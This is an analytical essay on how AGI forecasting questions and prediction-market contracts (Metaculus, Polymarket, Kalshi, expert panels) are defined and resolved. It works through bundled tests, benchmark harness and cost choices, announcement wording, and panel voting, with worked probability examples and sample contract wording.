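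Astra has done better on a harder game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast called CozyBlaze connected the model to the 3D puzzle game *Portal*, which it finished in 3,336 tool calls at a nominal cost of $571. A system that can do this could very likely explore 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. But a similar run of that game might not count, because CozyBlaze's software gave Astra the character's position as well as screenshots, and the criterion allows only visual input.

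The software also paused *Portal* while Astra was thinking. The run took about 24 hours, but the video with the pauses removed lasts about two hours. The criteria don't specify which duration counts as "real-time play". Both are under 100 hours here, but a model that thought for a minute before each one-second move would play less than two hours of the game in 100 hours.

A famous game also makes it hard to tell learning from recall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recommends testing AI systems on somewhat obscure games that they haven't already learned in training. Maps and walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* have been online for decades. A model that finds all 24 rooms by recalling a map has explored them, but a resolver might reasonably doubt that it learned the game.

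### The arithmetic of a bundle

Suppose that by some date three of the tests each have a 95% chance of having been passed, and the fourth has a 50% chance. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four have been passed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.429

Independence is unrealistic, because the same progress in AI helps with every test. At the other extreme, any world in which the hardest test has been passed is also one in which the other three have been. The joint probability is then 50%. So the answer is about 43% or 50%, depending on an assumption that nobody can check very well. (If the failures avoided each other as much as possible, it would be 35%.)

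Raising the probability of passing the three easy tests hardly changes the joint probability. If all three rise to 100%, the joint probability is 50%, whether the tests are independent or fully dependent. If the fourth rises to 95% instead, the joint probability is 81% under independence and 95% under full dependence. The joint probability can never be higher than the probability of the least likely test, so the median date for the whole bundle can't be earlier than the latest of the four medians.

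That latest median may have little to do with how difficult the task is. Suppose there's a 90% chance that some general system could explore the 24 rooms by the deadline and, if one could, a 55% chance that somebody would run the test properly and publish the result. The chance of a published pass is then 0.90 × 0.55, or 49.5%. Even if the capability were certain, the chance would rise only to 55%. The forecast would then depend mostly on whether anyone runs the test and publishes the result, a flaw that Parallel calls a trivial pathway.

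Requiring a single system to pass all four tests lowers the probability again. If each test has been passed by some system, and there's a 70% chance that one of those systems can pass all four, the range of 43–50% falls to 30–35%.

### Why the forecast moved later

In early 2020, forecasters expected the weaker question to resolve around 2051. In July 2023, the median was January 2026, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The later readings below include those for question 5121, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

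| Date of reading | Median for 3479 | Median for 5121 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony, on Metaculus |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

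Between August 2025 and June 2026, the weaker question's median date moved later by 14 months, even though AI systems kept improving. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick said in March that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT.

A median date can move later because time passes without the question resolving, as well as because forecasters lose confidence in AI progress. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date before January 9, 2026, 50% before April 19, 2027, and 75% before June 5, 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 34% of it lay before June 20, 2026, when the question was still open. Removing that 34% and finding the midpoint of the rest gives a new median of about May 2029. Assuming a constant monthly chance of resolution between the quartiles gives March 2029 instead.

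So a forecaster who learned nothing in those months except that the question hadn't resolved should have moved her median by about two years. The actual median moved by 14 months, which suggests that other news made forecasters slightly more optimistic. The calculation is rough because the community forecast combines many people's answers, some of which may be old. It also ignores the possibility that the question will resolve to a date that has already passed.

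In the eight months after October 2025, the weaker question's median moved eight months later, while the stronger question's median moved four months earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. This suggests that forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI in general. The passage of a few months should have had little effect on the stronger question, because its lower quartile in October 2025 was October 2028.

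Pessimism may still explain part of the shift in 2025. Between February and October, the stronger question's median moved from April 2030 to June 2033, which is more than the passage of time alone can explain. Some of that change could have come after August and affected both questions.

Another explanation is that forecasters realised how much depended on an old Atari game. One trader on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, bet NO on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". But forecasters didn't seem to think the game was beyond AI. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median date of February 28, 2026 for AI learning the game in under 30 minutes. The bundle allows 200 times as long, yet its own median date was more than a year later.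 Only 61 people had answered the Metaculus question, but their forecasts fit the idea that the hard part is getting one general system to do everything and having somebody record it.

By late October 2026 both medians had moved earlier again, the weaker question's by nearly ten months and the stronger one's by more than two years. Astra's release in September is the most likely cause, though the timing is the only evidence for it. The weaker question's lower quartile was September 23, 2026, which means forecasters put a quarter of the probability on dates that had passed at least a month earlier. Some of that probability probably comes from old forecasts, but some could come from people who expect a resolver to decide eventually that an existing system qualified as of the date its developer announced it.

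### The stronger question and its Turing test

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors question 5121, reproduces an older version of the criteria in full. Its tests need only be "completable by at least some humans", whereas the weaker question's tests are supposed to be easy for a typical graduate.

| Test | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Two hours, adversarial, with text, images and audio | No well-known test of this length and kind |
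| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 model car, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions | No well-known demonstration |
| MMLU, a question-and-answer dataset covering 57 subjects | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average | Average met, minimum doubtful |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | At least 90% of the interview-level problems solved at the first attempt | Developers now rarely report it |

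The unified-system clause is the same. The settlement rule differs slightly, since the author and two experts can resolve the question by vote even without a dispute.

Google reported an average of 90.0% on MMLU for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. The minimum of 75% in every subject is a separate problem because some answer keys are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75% and fail the whole criterion because of one subject's answer key.

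The Turing test is probably the most important of the four. Judges are instructed to try to expose the machine by asking interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants. A longer test is much harder for the machine to pass. If each probing question has a 3% chance of exposing it, the machine has an 89% chance of getting through four questions, which might fit in a short chat, but a 30% chance of getting through 40.

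The criteria don't specify the number of judges or a pass mark. Metaculus' administrators only have to consider the test well designed. A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has more detailed rules. Three judges each interview a computer and three humans, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the judges and be ranked at least as human as most of its human rivals.

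Even a clear pass mark doesn't limit the number of attempts. If each of three judges independently has a 70% chance of exposing a system, the system has about a 22% chance of fooling at least two of them. Over five such contests, its chance of passing at least once would be about 70%. Question 5121 requires a system to pass "reliably" but also accepts "a single demonstration", so it's unclear whether one success after four failures would count. A drafter could require the developer to register each contest in advance and report every result.

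Some critics object that only a system far beyond human ability could pass. AI systems are much better at some things than others, and an experienced judge will look for whatever they do worst. To pass the two-hour test, a machine has to be at human level in its weakest area, by which time it's likely to be superhuman in most others. It would also have to hide its strengths, since an ability like translating forty languages instantly would show the judge that it's a machine. The researcher Andy Matuschak, who considers GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", thinks the stronger question's criteria describe a weak superintelligence. If so, question 5121 will resolve well after the changes that most people want to be warned about.

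The objection is persuasive for a system that passes the test through general ability alone. But a developer could also train a system specifically to imitate a person in conversation, removing many of the weaknesses that would give it away without making it more useful at anything else.

Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the opposite worry, that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might satisfy the criteria. It suggests looking for a system with no fundamental barrier to running a company or developing medicines. The market gave a 76% chance that the bar is too low, but only seven people had traded, and it will be resolved by its creator's own opinion. Both complaints can be right, since the set of tests can require far too much skill at passing for human without testing the ability to run a company.

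### One benchmark, several scores

A benchmark score depends on more than the model, even when a question relies on a single modern benchmark with a published score.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI system learns to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, both published on the day of its release: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the puzzles to the model and returns its moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

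If a question set the threshold at 85% and didn't mention a harness, both sides could cite an official score. Live Science reports that many researchers have criticised the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. That's a good reason to exclude it from a comparison between models, but a weaker one if the question is about what AI can do, since customers use a model together with its memory features. The drafter has to decide whether the question is about comparing models or about what AI can do, and name the harness accordingly.

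A higher-scoring run can cost less than a lower-scoring one. The run that scored 99.9% cost $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,000, so a $20,000 cap would count only the higher score. A cap is still useful, because without one a developer could pass by paying for a huge number of attempts. The drafter should set the cap after checking what real runs cost, and say whether it covers one run or all the attempts that led up to it.

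It also matters who runs the test. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while OpenAI's website later gave 99.9%. OpenAI also changed a published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes to the prompts, software or computing budget to get the best score. If a question accepts whatever score is on a developer's website, its answer could change within a week. It's safer to name an outside evaluator who keeps the test problems private, which also avoids the training-data problem in the SAT criterion.

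Benchmark problems can themselves be faulty. SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether AI can fix real software, needed a cleaned-up edition called SWE-bench Verified because many of the original tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. Developers who screened a sample for OpenAI in 2024 rejected 68% of the tasks. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The 98% that OpenAI reports for Astra on the hardest tier is for this revised version. If a question written in 2025 said only "FrontierMath Tier 4", the resolver wouldn't know which version counts.

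Some benchmarks change by design. LiveCodeBench Pro keeps adding new competition problems so that models can't have seen the answers in training. This makes it better for comparing current models but worse for long-range forecasting questions, because a score of 80% may mean something different once the problems have changed.

Most of these problems have a fairly simple remedy in the criteria. An invented example for ARC-AGI-3 might read:

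> This question resolves YES if ARC Prize reports before January 1, 2028 that one publicly named system has scored at least 85% on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set, using the Standard harness as it was on the day this question opened, in a single run costing no more than $30,000. Scores that only the developer reports don't count. If ARC Prize corrects or removes faulty tasks, the corrected set applies, but a new edition with a different design doesn't replace the set. If ARC Prize stops running the set before any system qualifies, Metaculus will annul the question.

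Under this wording, Astra's release wouldn't have resolved the question, because its 99.9% came from the other harness. But the wording also excludes systems that depend on their developer's memory features, and it relies on one organisation to keep running an old test after developers have lost interest in it. A drafter could name a successor test in advance, but then somebody would have to show that the same score on the new test was about as hard to reach.

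Even a perfectly specified score might not mean much for AGI. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, wrote that his organisation had made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove a system was AGI. He called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". The benchmark's puzzles are closed and predictable, and leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

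### Graded batteries

A question that bundles four tests resolves the same way whether a system fails one or all four. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead gives each system a percentage score. Hendrycks also led the work on MMLU and APPS, the two datasets used in question 5121. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on decades of psychological testing.

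The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

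A forecaster can learn more from these scores than from a bundle that has been unresolved for six years, because they show how much changed between two models and where the gaps are. A question could ask for the highest score by a given date, and forecasters could still disagree about the answer even if no system came near 100%.

The equal weights are hard to defend, though. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, and three of the ten components measure memory. GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 52% if long-term memory storage counted double, and rise to about 61% if mathematics did. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a question with a 60% threshold would resolve differently under each.

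Averaging also allows strengths to make up for a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember the next day what a colleague had taught it. A question writer could require 90% overall and at least half marks in every ability, but then one neglected ability could again delay the answer, which is a milder form of the bundle's problem. Another compromise is to require most of the tests instead of all of them, as Gary Marcus's bet on ten tasks does.

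The battery covers only cognition, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could assemble the Ferrari. The paper describes many of the tests as tasks for people to set and mark, so two evaluators could give the same system different scores. A question that uses the battery should name the evaluator and fix the test materials, as it should for a single benchmark.

A scale without any tests leaves still more to the person applying it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes four stages of AGI that the research firm Forrester set out in August 2025, from "competent" to "perhaps superintelligent". Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. It expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030 and has now declared that it's here. To its credit, Forrester published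 the definition before declaring that AGI had arrived, but it didn't specify how much learning or tool-building is enough, so someone forecasting the second stage would mostly be predicting what Forrester will decide.

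## Criteria that rest on a company's announcement

An announcement contract pays if a company says it has AGI, whether or not the company is right, so the exchange doesn't have to define AGI.

Exchanges have good reason to prefer contracts that settle on a company's announcement, because anyone can read a press release in a few minutes, while running a two-hour Turing test takes judges and money.

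Resolving a question by a company's announcement works best when the company itself decides the outcome. In November 2026, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on whether Jensen Huang would return as Nvidia's chief executive. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*, reports that they traded more than $11 million across three related contracts and that the odds reversed within minutes of Nvidia's announcement. The earlier odds had been a poor guide, but the announcement left little to dispute because Nvidia chooses its own chief executive. The same method works less well for a claim by OpenAI that Astra is an AGI, because OpenAI doesn't decide whether that is true.

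### The terms of the contracts

Polymarket opened its contract on October 28, 2025. The title uses "achieved", but according to Struct's copy of the rules, the contract pays out if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" an AGI. Kalshi's rule, which the crypto wallet Solflare reproduces in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, is shorter and uses a different verb from "achieved" or "created".

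| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Who must speak | OpenAI or an official representative | OpenAI |
| What they must announce | That it has "created" an AGI | That it has "attained" AGI |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | Separate contracts for before 2027, 2028 and 2030 |
| Evidence | Official information from OpenAI, and also a consensus of credible reporting | "Outcome verified from OpenAI" |

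Neither set of rules defines AGI or requires evidence for the claim. Traders can easily miss this. A background note on Struct's copy mentions an independent panel that has to verify AGI claims. That requirement comes from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft and isn't in Polymarket's rules. The panel could have affected whether OpenAI would make the claim, but the contract would pay on the claim alone. A commenter on a similar Manifold question, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, made a similar mistake, arguing that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another trader replied that OpenAI only had to claim it.

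### What Brockman, Huang and Marcus said

At the launch briefing for Astra on September 3, 2026, Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The newsletter Tech Trenches quotes the remark and also reports that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Fried, Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and when reporters asked whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

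Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition and that OpenAI's official account hadn't used the term. Its launch posts listed benchmark results.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, objected to both men's statements. According to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, he said that such a conclusion needs a clear definition of AGI and convincing evidence that the system meets it. His objection to the claim is fair, but it wouldn't help a trader holding NO, because the contracts would pay on an announcement even without a definition.

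### Did OpenAI announce AGI?

Huang's post is the easier one to rule on. Nvidia supplies OpenAI and has invested in it, but Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, so his post can't settle either contract. Kalshi has also listed a version that covers any company. If its wording matches the OpenAI contract, the condition is that "any company announces that they have attained AGI." The drafter almost certainly meant the company's own AGI, and Huang was crediting another firm's model, though someone could argue that he speaks for a company and did announce AGI.

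Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at OpenAI's product launch briefing, so he very likely counts as an official representative. Kalshi's rule doesn't use the phrase "official representative". His words might still count as OpenAI's, since a company can speak only through people, but "verified from OpenAI" suggests the resolver should look for something the company itself published.

The dispute is mostly about the word "announces". The case for YES is that Brockman, a senior officer, told the press at an official event that the company had achieved AGI, presumably knowing they would print it. His closing line also dropped the qualifier "personally". The case for NO is that he deliberately separated his opinion from the company's position. People don't usually announce something and then invite the audience to decide whether it's true. If OpenAI had wanted to declare AGI, it could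 have done so in the launch posts.

The differences between "created", "achieved" and "attained" probably matter less. A company that has reached AGI by training a model has created one in the ordinary sense. But "created an artificial general intelligence" requires a particular system to be AGI, and Brockman said only that this one "might" be. "Welcome to the AGI era" is weaker still, since someone could say that because of where the technology is heading.

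Polymarket's rules have no tie-break between credible reporting and OpenAI's own information, so press coverage still has to be considered. Several outlets attributed the claim to OpenAI. Fried's headline attributes the words "Welcome to the AGI era" to the company, and a Motley Fool article, excerpted in finanzen.at's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived. Here's How to Invest* (2026), describes it as boasting that humanity had entered that era. The Next Web instead separates Brockman's view from the company's posts. A trader holding YES could argue that the sources don't conflict because OpenAI never denied what its president said, while one holding NO could answer that the primary source doesn't address the claim and that a headline about an "era" isn't a report that OpenAI announced an AGI. Stories such as Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) don't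 help either side, since they report what Huang said.

NO is the better reading of both contracts, clearly for Kalshi's and by a smaller margin for Polymarket's. YES requires reading every clause in favor of counting Brockman's statement, and by saying "for me personally" he explicitly signaled that he wasn't making the company's announcement. Still, a careful resolver could reach YES on Polymarket's wording without misreading it.

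There's no sign that Polymarket ruled on the remarks or clarified its rules. Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published on September 7, promised to report what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027, which suggests that the contract was still trading four days after the briefing. There is no known later price, proposed settlement or dispute. It is also unclear how Kalshi responded, or whether either exchange's contract was still open in December 2026.

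Any price from after the briefing would need careful interpretation. Suppose a trader thought there was a 20% chance that the resolver would accept Brockman's words and, failing that, a 5% chance of a plainer announcement before the deadline. A YES share would be worth 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24 cents, to her, and 20 of those cents would depend on how the resolver interprets what Brockman has already said.

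### What moved the price in March

The earlier prices show how traders valued the contracts before the September dispute.

| Reading | Contract | Price of YES | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Kalshi and Polymarket, announcement in 2026 | 11–15% | The Information |
| Mid-May 2026 | Polymarket, before 2027 | 14% | Struct |
| Early June 2026 | Polymarket, before 2027 | 12% | ClearMarket |
| Undated | Kalshi, before 2027 | 15% | Solflare |
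| Undated | Kalshi, before 2028 | 26% | Solflare |
| Undated | Kalshi, before 2030 | 44% | Solflare |

Polymarket's price reportedly jumped from 15% to 30% because of a remark by Huang. In an interview released on March 22, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, explains that the definition was Fridman's: a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang relied on Fridman's not having said the company had to last ("didn't say forever"). A background note on another copy of the Polymarket page from Struct also says Huang "briefly spiked odds", but gives no figures.

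Huang's remark could not have triggered a payout, because that required an announcement from OpenAI. The rise from 15% to 30% multiplied the odds by about 2.4, from 15:85 to 30:70. For that to be a reasonable reaction, Huang would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to make such a remark if OpenAI was going to announce AGI by the end of 2026 as if it wasn't. He might have heard something from a major customer, or his remark might have made it less embarrassing for OpenAI to use the word. Neither explanation seems strong enough to justify doubling the price, since he was answering a question about a podcaster's definition and, in the same interview, ruled out AI agents building a company like Nvidia.

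Some traders may have misread the rules and thought that Huang's claim counted. Others may have bought because they expected the headline to attract more buyers. Buying for that reason can be profitable even for someone who expects the contract to resolve NO.

Thin trading makes all of these explanations more plausible, because a few people can move the price. A list of trades on Struct from spring 2026 has 50 entries covering about three days. Forty-four were for less than $50, and the largest was for about $1,860. One trader bought 15 YES shares at 12 cents and soon sold them at 10.6 cents, losing more than a tenth, though there was no obvious news. According to the comments on the Manifold question about 2025, a single bet of 500 units of play money moved the price from 23% to 15%.

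The jump didn't last. Someone who bought NO at 70 cents at the peak could have sold it for about 86 cents in mid-May, though probably not in large quantities. The reported 30% is therefore better evidence of what a few people would pay after a striking headline than of a change in informed opinion about OpenAI, and it is even weaker evidence of how close anyone was to AGI.

Kalshi's market is larger, with about $810,000 traded on its OpenAI series according to Solflare's *Big Tech & Business*. Its prices put the chance of an announcement by OpenAI at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If OpenAI makes no announcement before 2027, the chance of one during 2027 is therefore (26 − 15)/85, or about 13%. The same calculation for 2028 and 2029 together gives (44 − 26)/74, or 24%, which is again about 13% a year. Traders who were mainly forecasting fast-improving technology might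 assign a rising chance to each year, so the flat rate looks more like a forecast of what OpenAI will choose to say. This is weak evidence, because long-dated prices also reflect traders' reluctance to lock up money for years.

### Why a company would say it, or avoid saying it

OpenAI has reasons to claim AGI whether or not it has achieved it, because a claim attracts customers, recruits and investors. Tech Trenches notes that the company closed a funding round in March at a valuation of $852 billion and confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. But a company preparing to sell shares to the public has to be careful about what it formally tells investors. An executive's personal opinion gets much of the same publicity with less legal risk, which may be why Brockman presented his view as personal.

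A contract can make a company more or less likely to announce AGI. Until April 27, 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were set to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The two companies then agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. Brockman was referring to this when he said at the briefing that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The change removed a financial reward for declaring AGI, but it also removed Microsoft's main reason to fight a declaration, so it's not obvious whether a trader should have raised or lowered her forecast.

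The prospect of regulation is probably one reason companies hold back from formally declaring AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company that formally declared AGI while its chief scientist was making that argument would invite governments to intervene.

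Suppliers have fewer reasons to hold back. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra, and Huang said in the same post that 400,000 more were coming. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". In Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Marcus asks whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim, but Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after the post.

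These incentives make an announcement weak evidence of capability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI has AGI. She thinks OpenAI would announce AGI 50% of the time if it had AGI and 10% of the time if it didn't. An announcement should then raise her estimate to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or about 36%. If she thinks the company has more to gain from a false claim, and would make one 30% of the time if it lacked AGI, the same announcement should raise her estimate only to about 16%.

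A company's silence about AGI isn't very informative either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", and a company that thinks so could build AGI and call it something else. An announcement may also omit the most relevant evidence. OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, is closer than most benchmarks to the definition of AGI in the company's charter. Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in Astra's launch announcement or system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests.

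Forecasters could also gauge AI's expected effects from market prices that don't depend on how a company describes its product. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real interest rates are a clearer signal than share prices, because each percentage point of extra growth should raise them by roughly a point. He said that Astra hadn't raised them much. Real interest rates reflect expected growth rather than AI capability.

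Announcement contracts are still useful to people who care about the announcement itself. A regulator or a rival's press office might want to know whether to prepare for one. Before April 2026, the answer also mattered directly to Microsoft's investors. Some traders may have inside knowledge, since a few executives would decide on the wording and many employees might see a draft. The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were rushing to stop their staff from betting on confidential information. Such bets would make the price a better forecast of what OpenAI will say, but whoever took the other side would probably lose money.

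Forecasters can also pair the announcement contract with a capability question that has the same deadline. If the announcement trades at 25% and an independent test of the same idea of AGI trades at 5%, the prices imply at least a 20% chance that OpenAI will make the claim without any system having passed the test by the deadline.

### Wording that would have settled it

The Manifold question about 2025 specifies whose claim counts more clearly than Polymarket's rules do. It accepts a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman", so nobody could have disputed whether Brockman qualified. "Claims" is also easier to satisfy than "announces". If the question had covered 2026, it would probably have resolved YES, although a trader could still have disputed that result over the word "personally".

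Another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, lists press releases, blog posts and statements from key executives as official communications. It also requires the statement to be about a named model and to come "on release", so it is clear what OpenAI is supposed to have created and when. But its rules include a typical definition of AGI without making clear whether the model has to meet it, which gives traders something else to dispute.

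An invented contract that would have handled September 2026 might read:

> This contract resolves YES if OpenAI states on its website or a verified company account that it has created, achieved, attained or reached AGI, or that one of its systems is AGI. OpenAI must make the statement after the contract opens and before January 1, 2027, Eastern Time. A statement by an executive counts only if OpenAI publishes it in one of those places as the company's position. Personal opinions, predictions, references to an "AGI era", and statements by investors, suppliers or partners don't count. The statement must use "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence", but needs no definition or evidence. Press reports may help the resolver find a statement but can't replace it. A later retraction doesn't change the result.

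Brockman's remarks at the briefing would not have met these terms. A drafter who wants them to count can replace the second sentence with "A statement by OpenAI's chief executive, president or chief scientist that he or she believes OpenAI has achieved AGI also counts, wherever it is made and even as a personal opinion", and delete "Personal opinions" from the third. The fourth sentence would also have to change, because Brockman's "For me personally, I do think we're there" doesn't contain the term AGI. It could read "The statement must use 'AGI' or 'artificial general intelligence', or clearly refer to AGI in context, but needs no definition or evidence". With these changes, his remark would have resolved the contract YES on September 3.

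## Criteria settled by the judgement of a panel

A contract that settles on a company's announcement depends on what the company with the most to gain decides to say. A drafter can instead leave the decision to outsiders by having the question resolve YES if a named group agrees that AGI exists. This is called intersubjective resolution. A panel can weigh evidence that no test covers, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgement as well as the technology's progress.

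### Questions that no measurement can settle

In 2019, Parallel, the company behind the AI Forecasting Dictionary, set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting project could ask them for a ruling. Parallel hoped the council would allow questions that measurements alone couldn't settle.

Some of these questions are about what somebody could have done. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted that by 2020 an AI would learn superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. She was very probably right about the technology, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess and Go that way, but her forecast would count as wrong if nobody had built the Othello program. A council could rule on whether someone with 2020 technology and a stated budget could have built it. Parallel suggested requiring more than 95% confidence.

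The same method would help with the Atari game in Metaculus' weaker AGI question. In the earlier example, there was a 90% chance that some system could explore the 24 rooms, but only a 49.5% chance that anyone would run the test and publish a pass. If a council gave the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the system was capable, the chance of a YES would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which is much closer to the 90% that people care about. But nobody could check the council's ruling without running the test.

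Parallel also proposed that the council compare results when researchers move from one benchmark to another, and interpret terms such as "hard-coded domain knowledge". It considered questions about opinions too, such as how plausible a research agenda will seem to a particular evaluator in three years. It recommended that these questions use evaluators whose opinions are harder to forecast than the underlying event, because otherwise forecasters will study the evaluator instead. For example, if a judge has insisted for years that language models can never be intelligent, his old articles are a better guide to his vote than the latest system is.

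### Choosing the members and the vote

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

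The institute invited people policymakers would be likely to consult, using records such as citation counts, conference papers and employers. But people who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good in which many people worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for this by giving some answers more weight than others, and Murphy and colleagues found that this barely changed the panel's forecasts.

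Weighting could still change the result of a vote. Suppose 80% of the members with ties to effective altruism say AGI exists and 40% of the others agree. If the first group makes up 28% of the panel, the total is 51% and the question resolves YES. If weighting reduces that group's share of the vote to 14%, the total is 46% and the question doesn't resolve YES. The drafter should therefore specify whether the votes are weighted.

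Who appoints the panel matters too. In Metaculus' weaker AGI question, the author chooses the two experts who vote alongside him if there is a dispute. Naming the judges when the question opens would let forecasters study them, but some judges will retire, die or take jobs at AI companies before the deadline. A rule for choosing judges can also be used to replace them, and it makes it harder for anyone to pack the panel later.

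Judges also need good evidence, and the same mistake can mislead them all. LEAP told its respondents that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, based on an early draft of a research paper. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Adding more respondents wouldn't have corrected the error, because they would have seen the same number.

The number of votes needed for a YES involves a trade-off. Suppose nine judges vote independently, and each has a 60% chance of recognising an AGI and a 20% chance of mistaking another system for one.

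| Votes needed | Chance of accepting a real AGI | Chance of accepting a system that isn't one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 73% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 48% | 0.3% |

Requiring one more vote nearly eliminates false positives but makes the panel miss a real AGI more than half the time. If the judges all rely on the same demonstration, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a large panel will be little better than a single judge.

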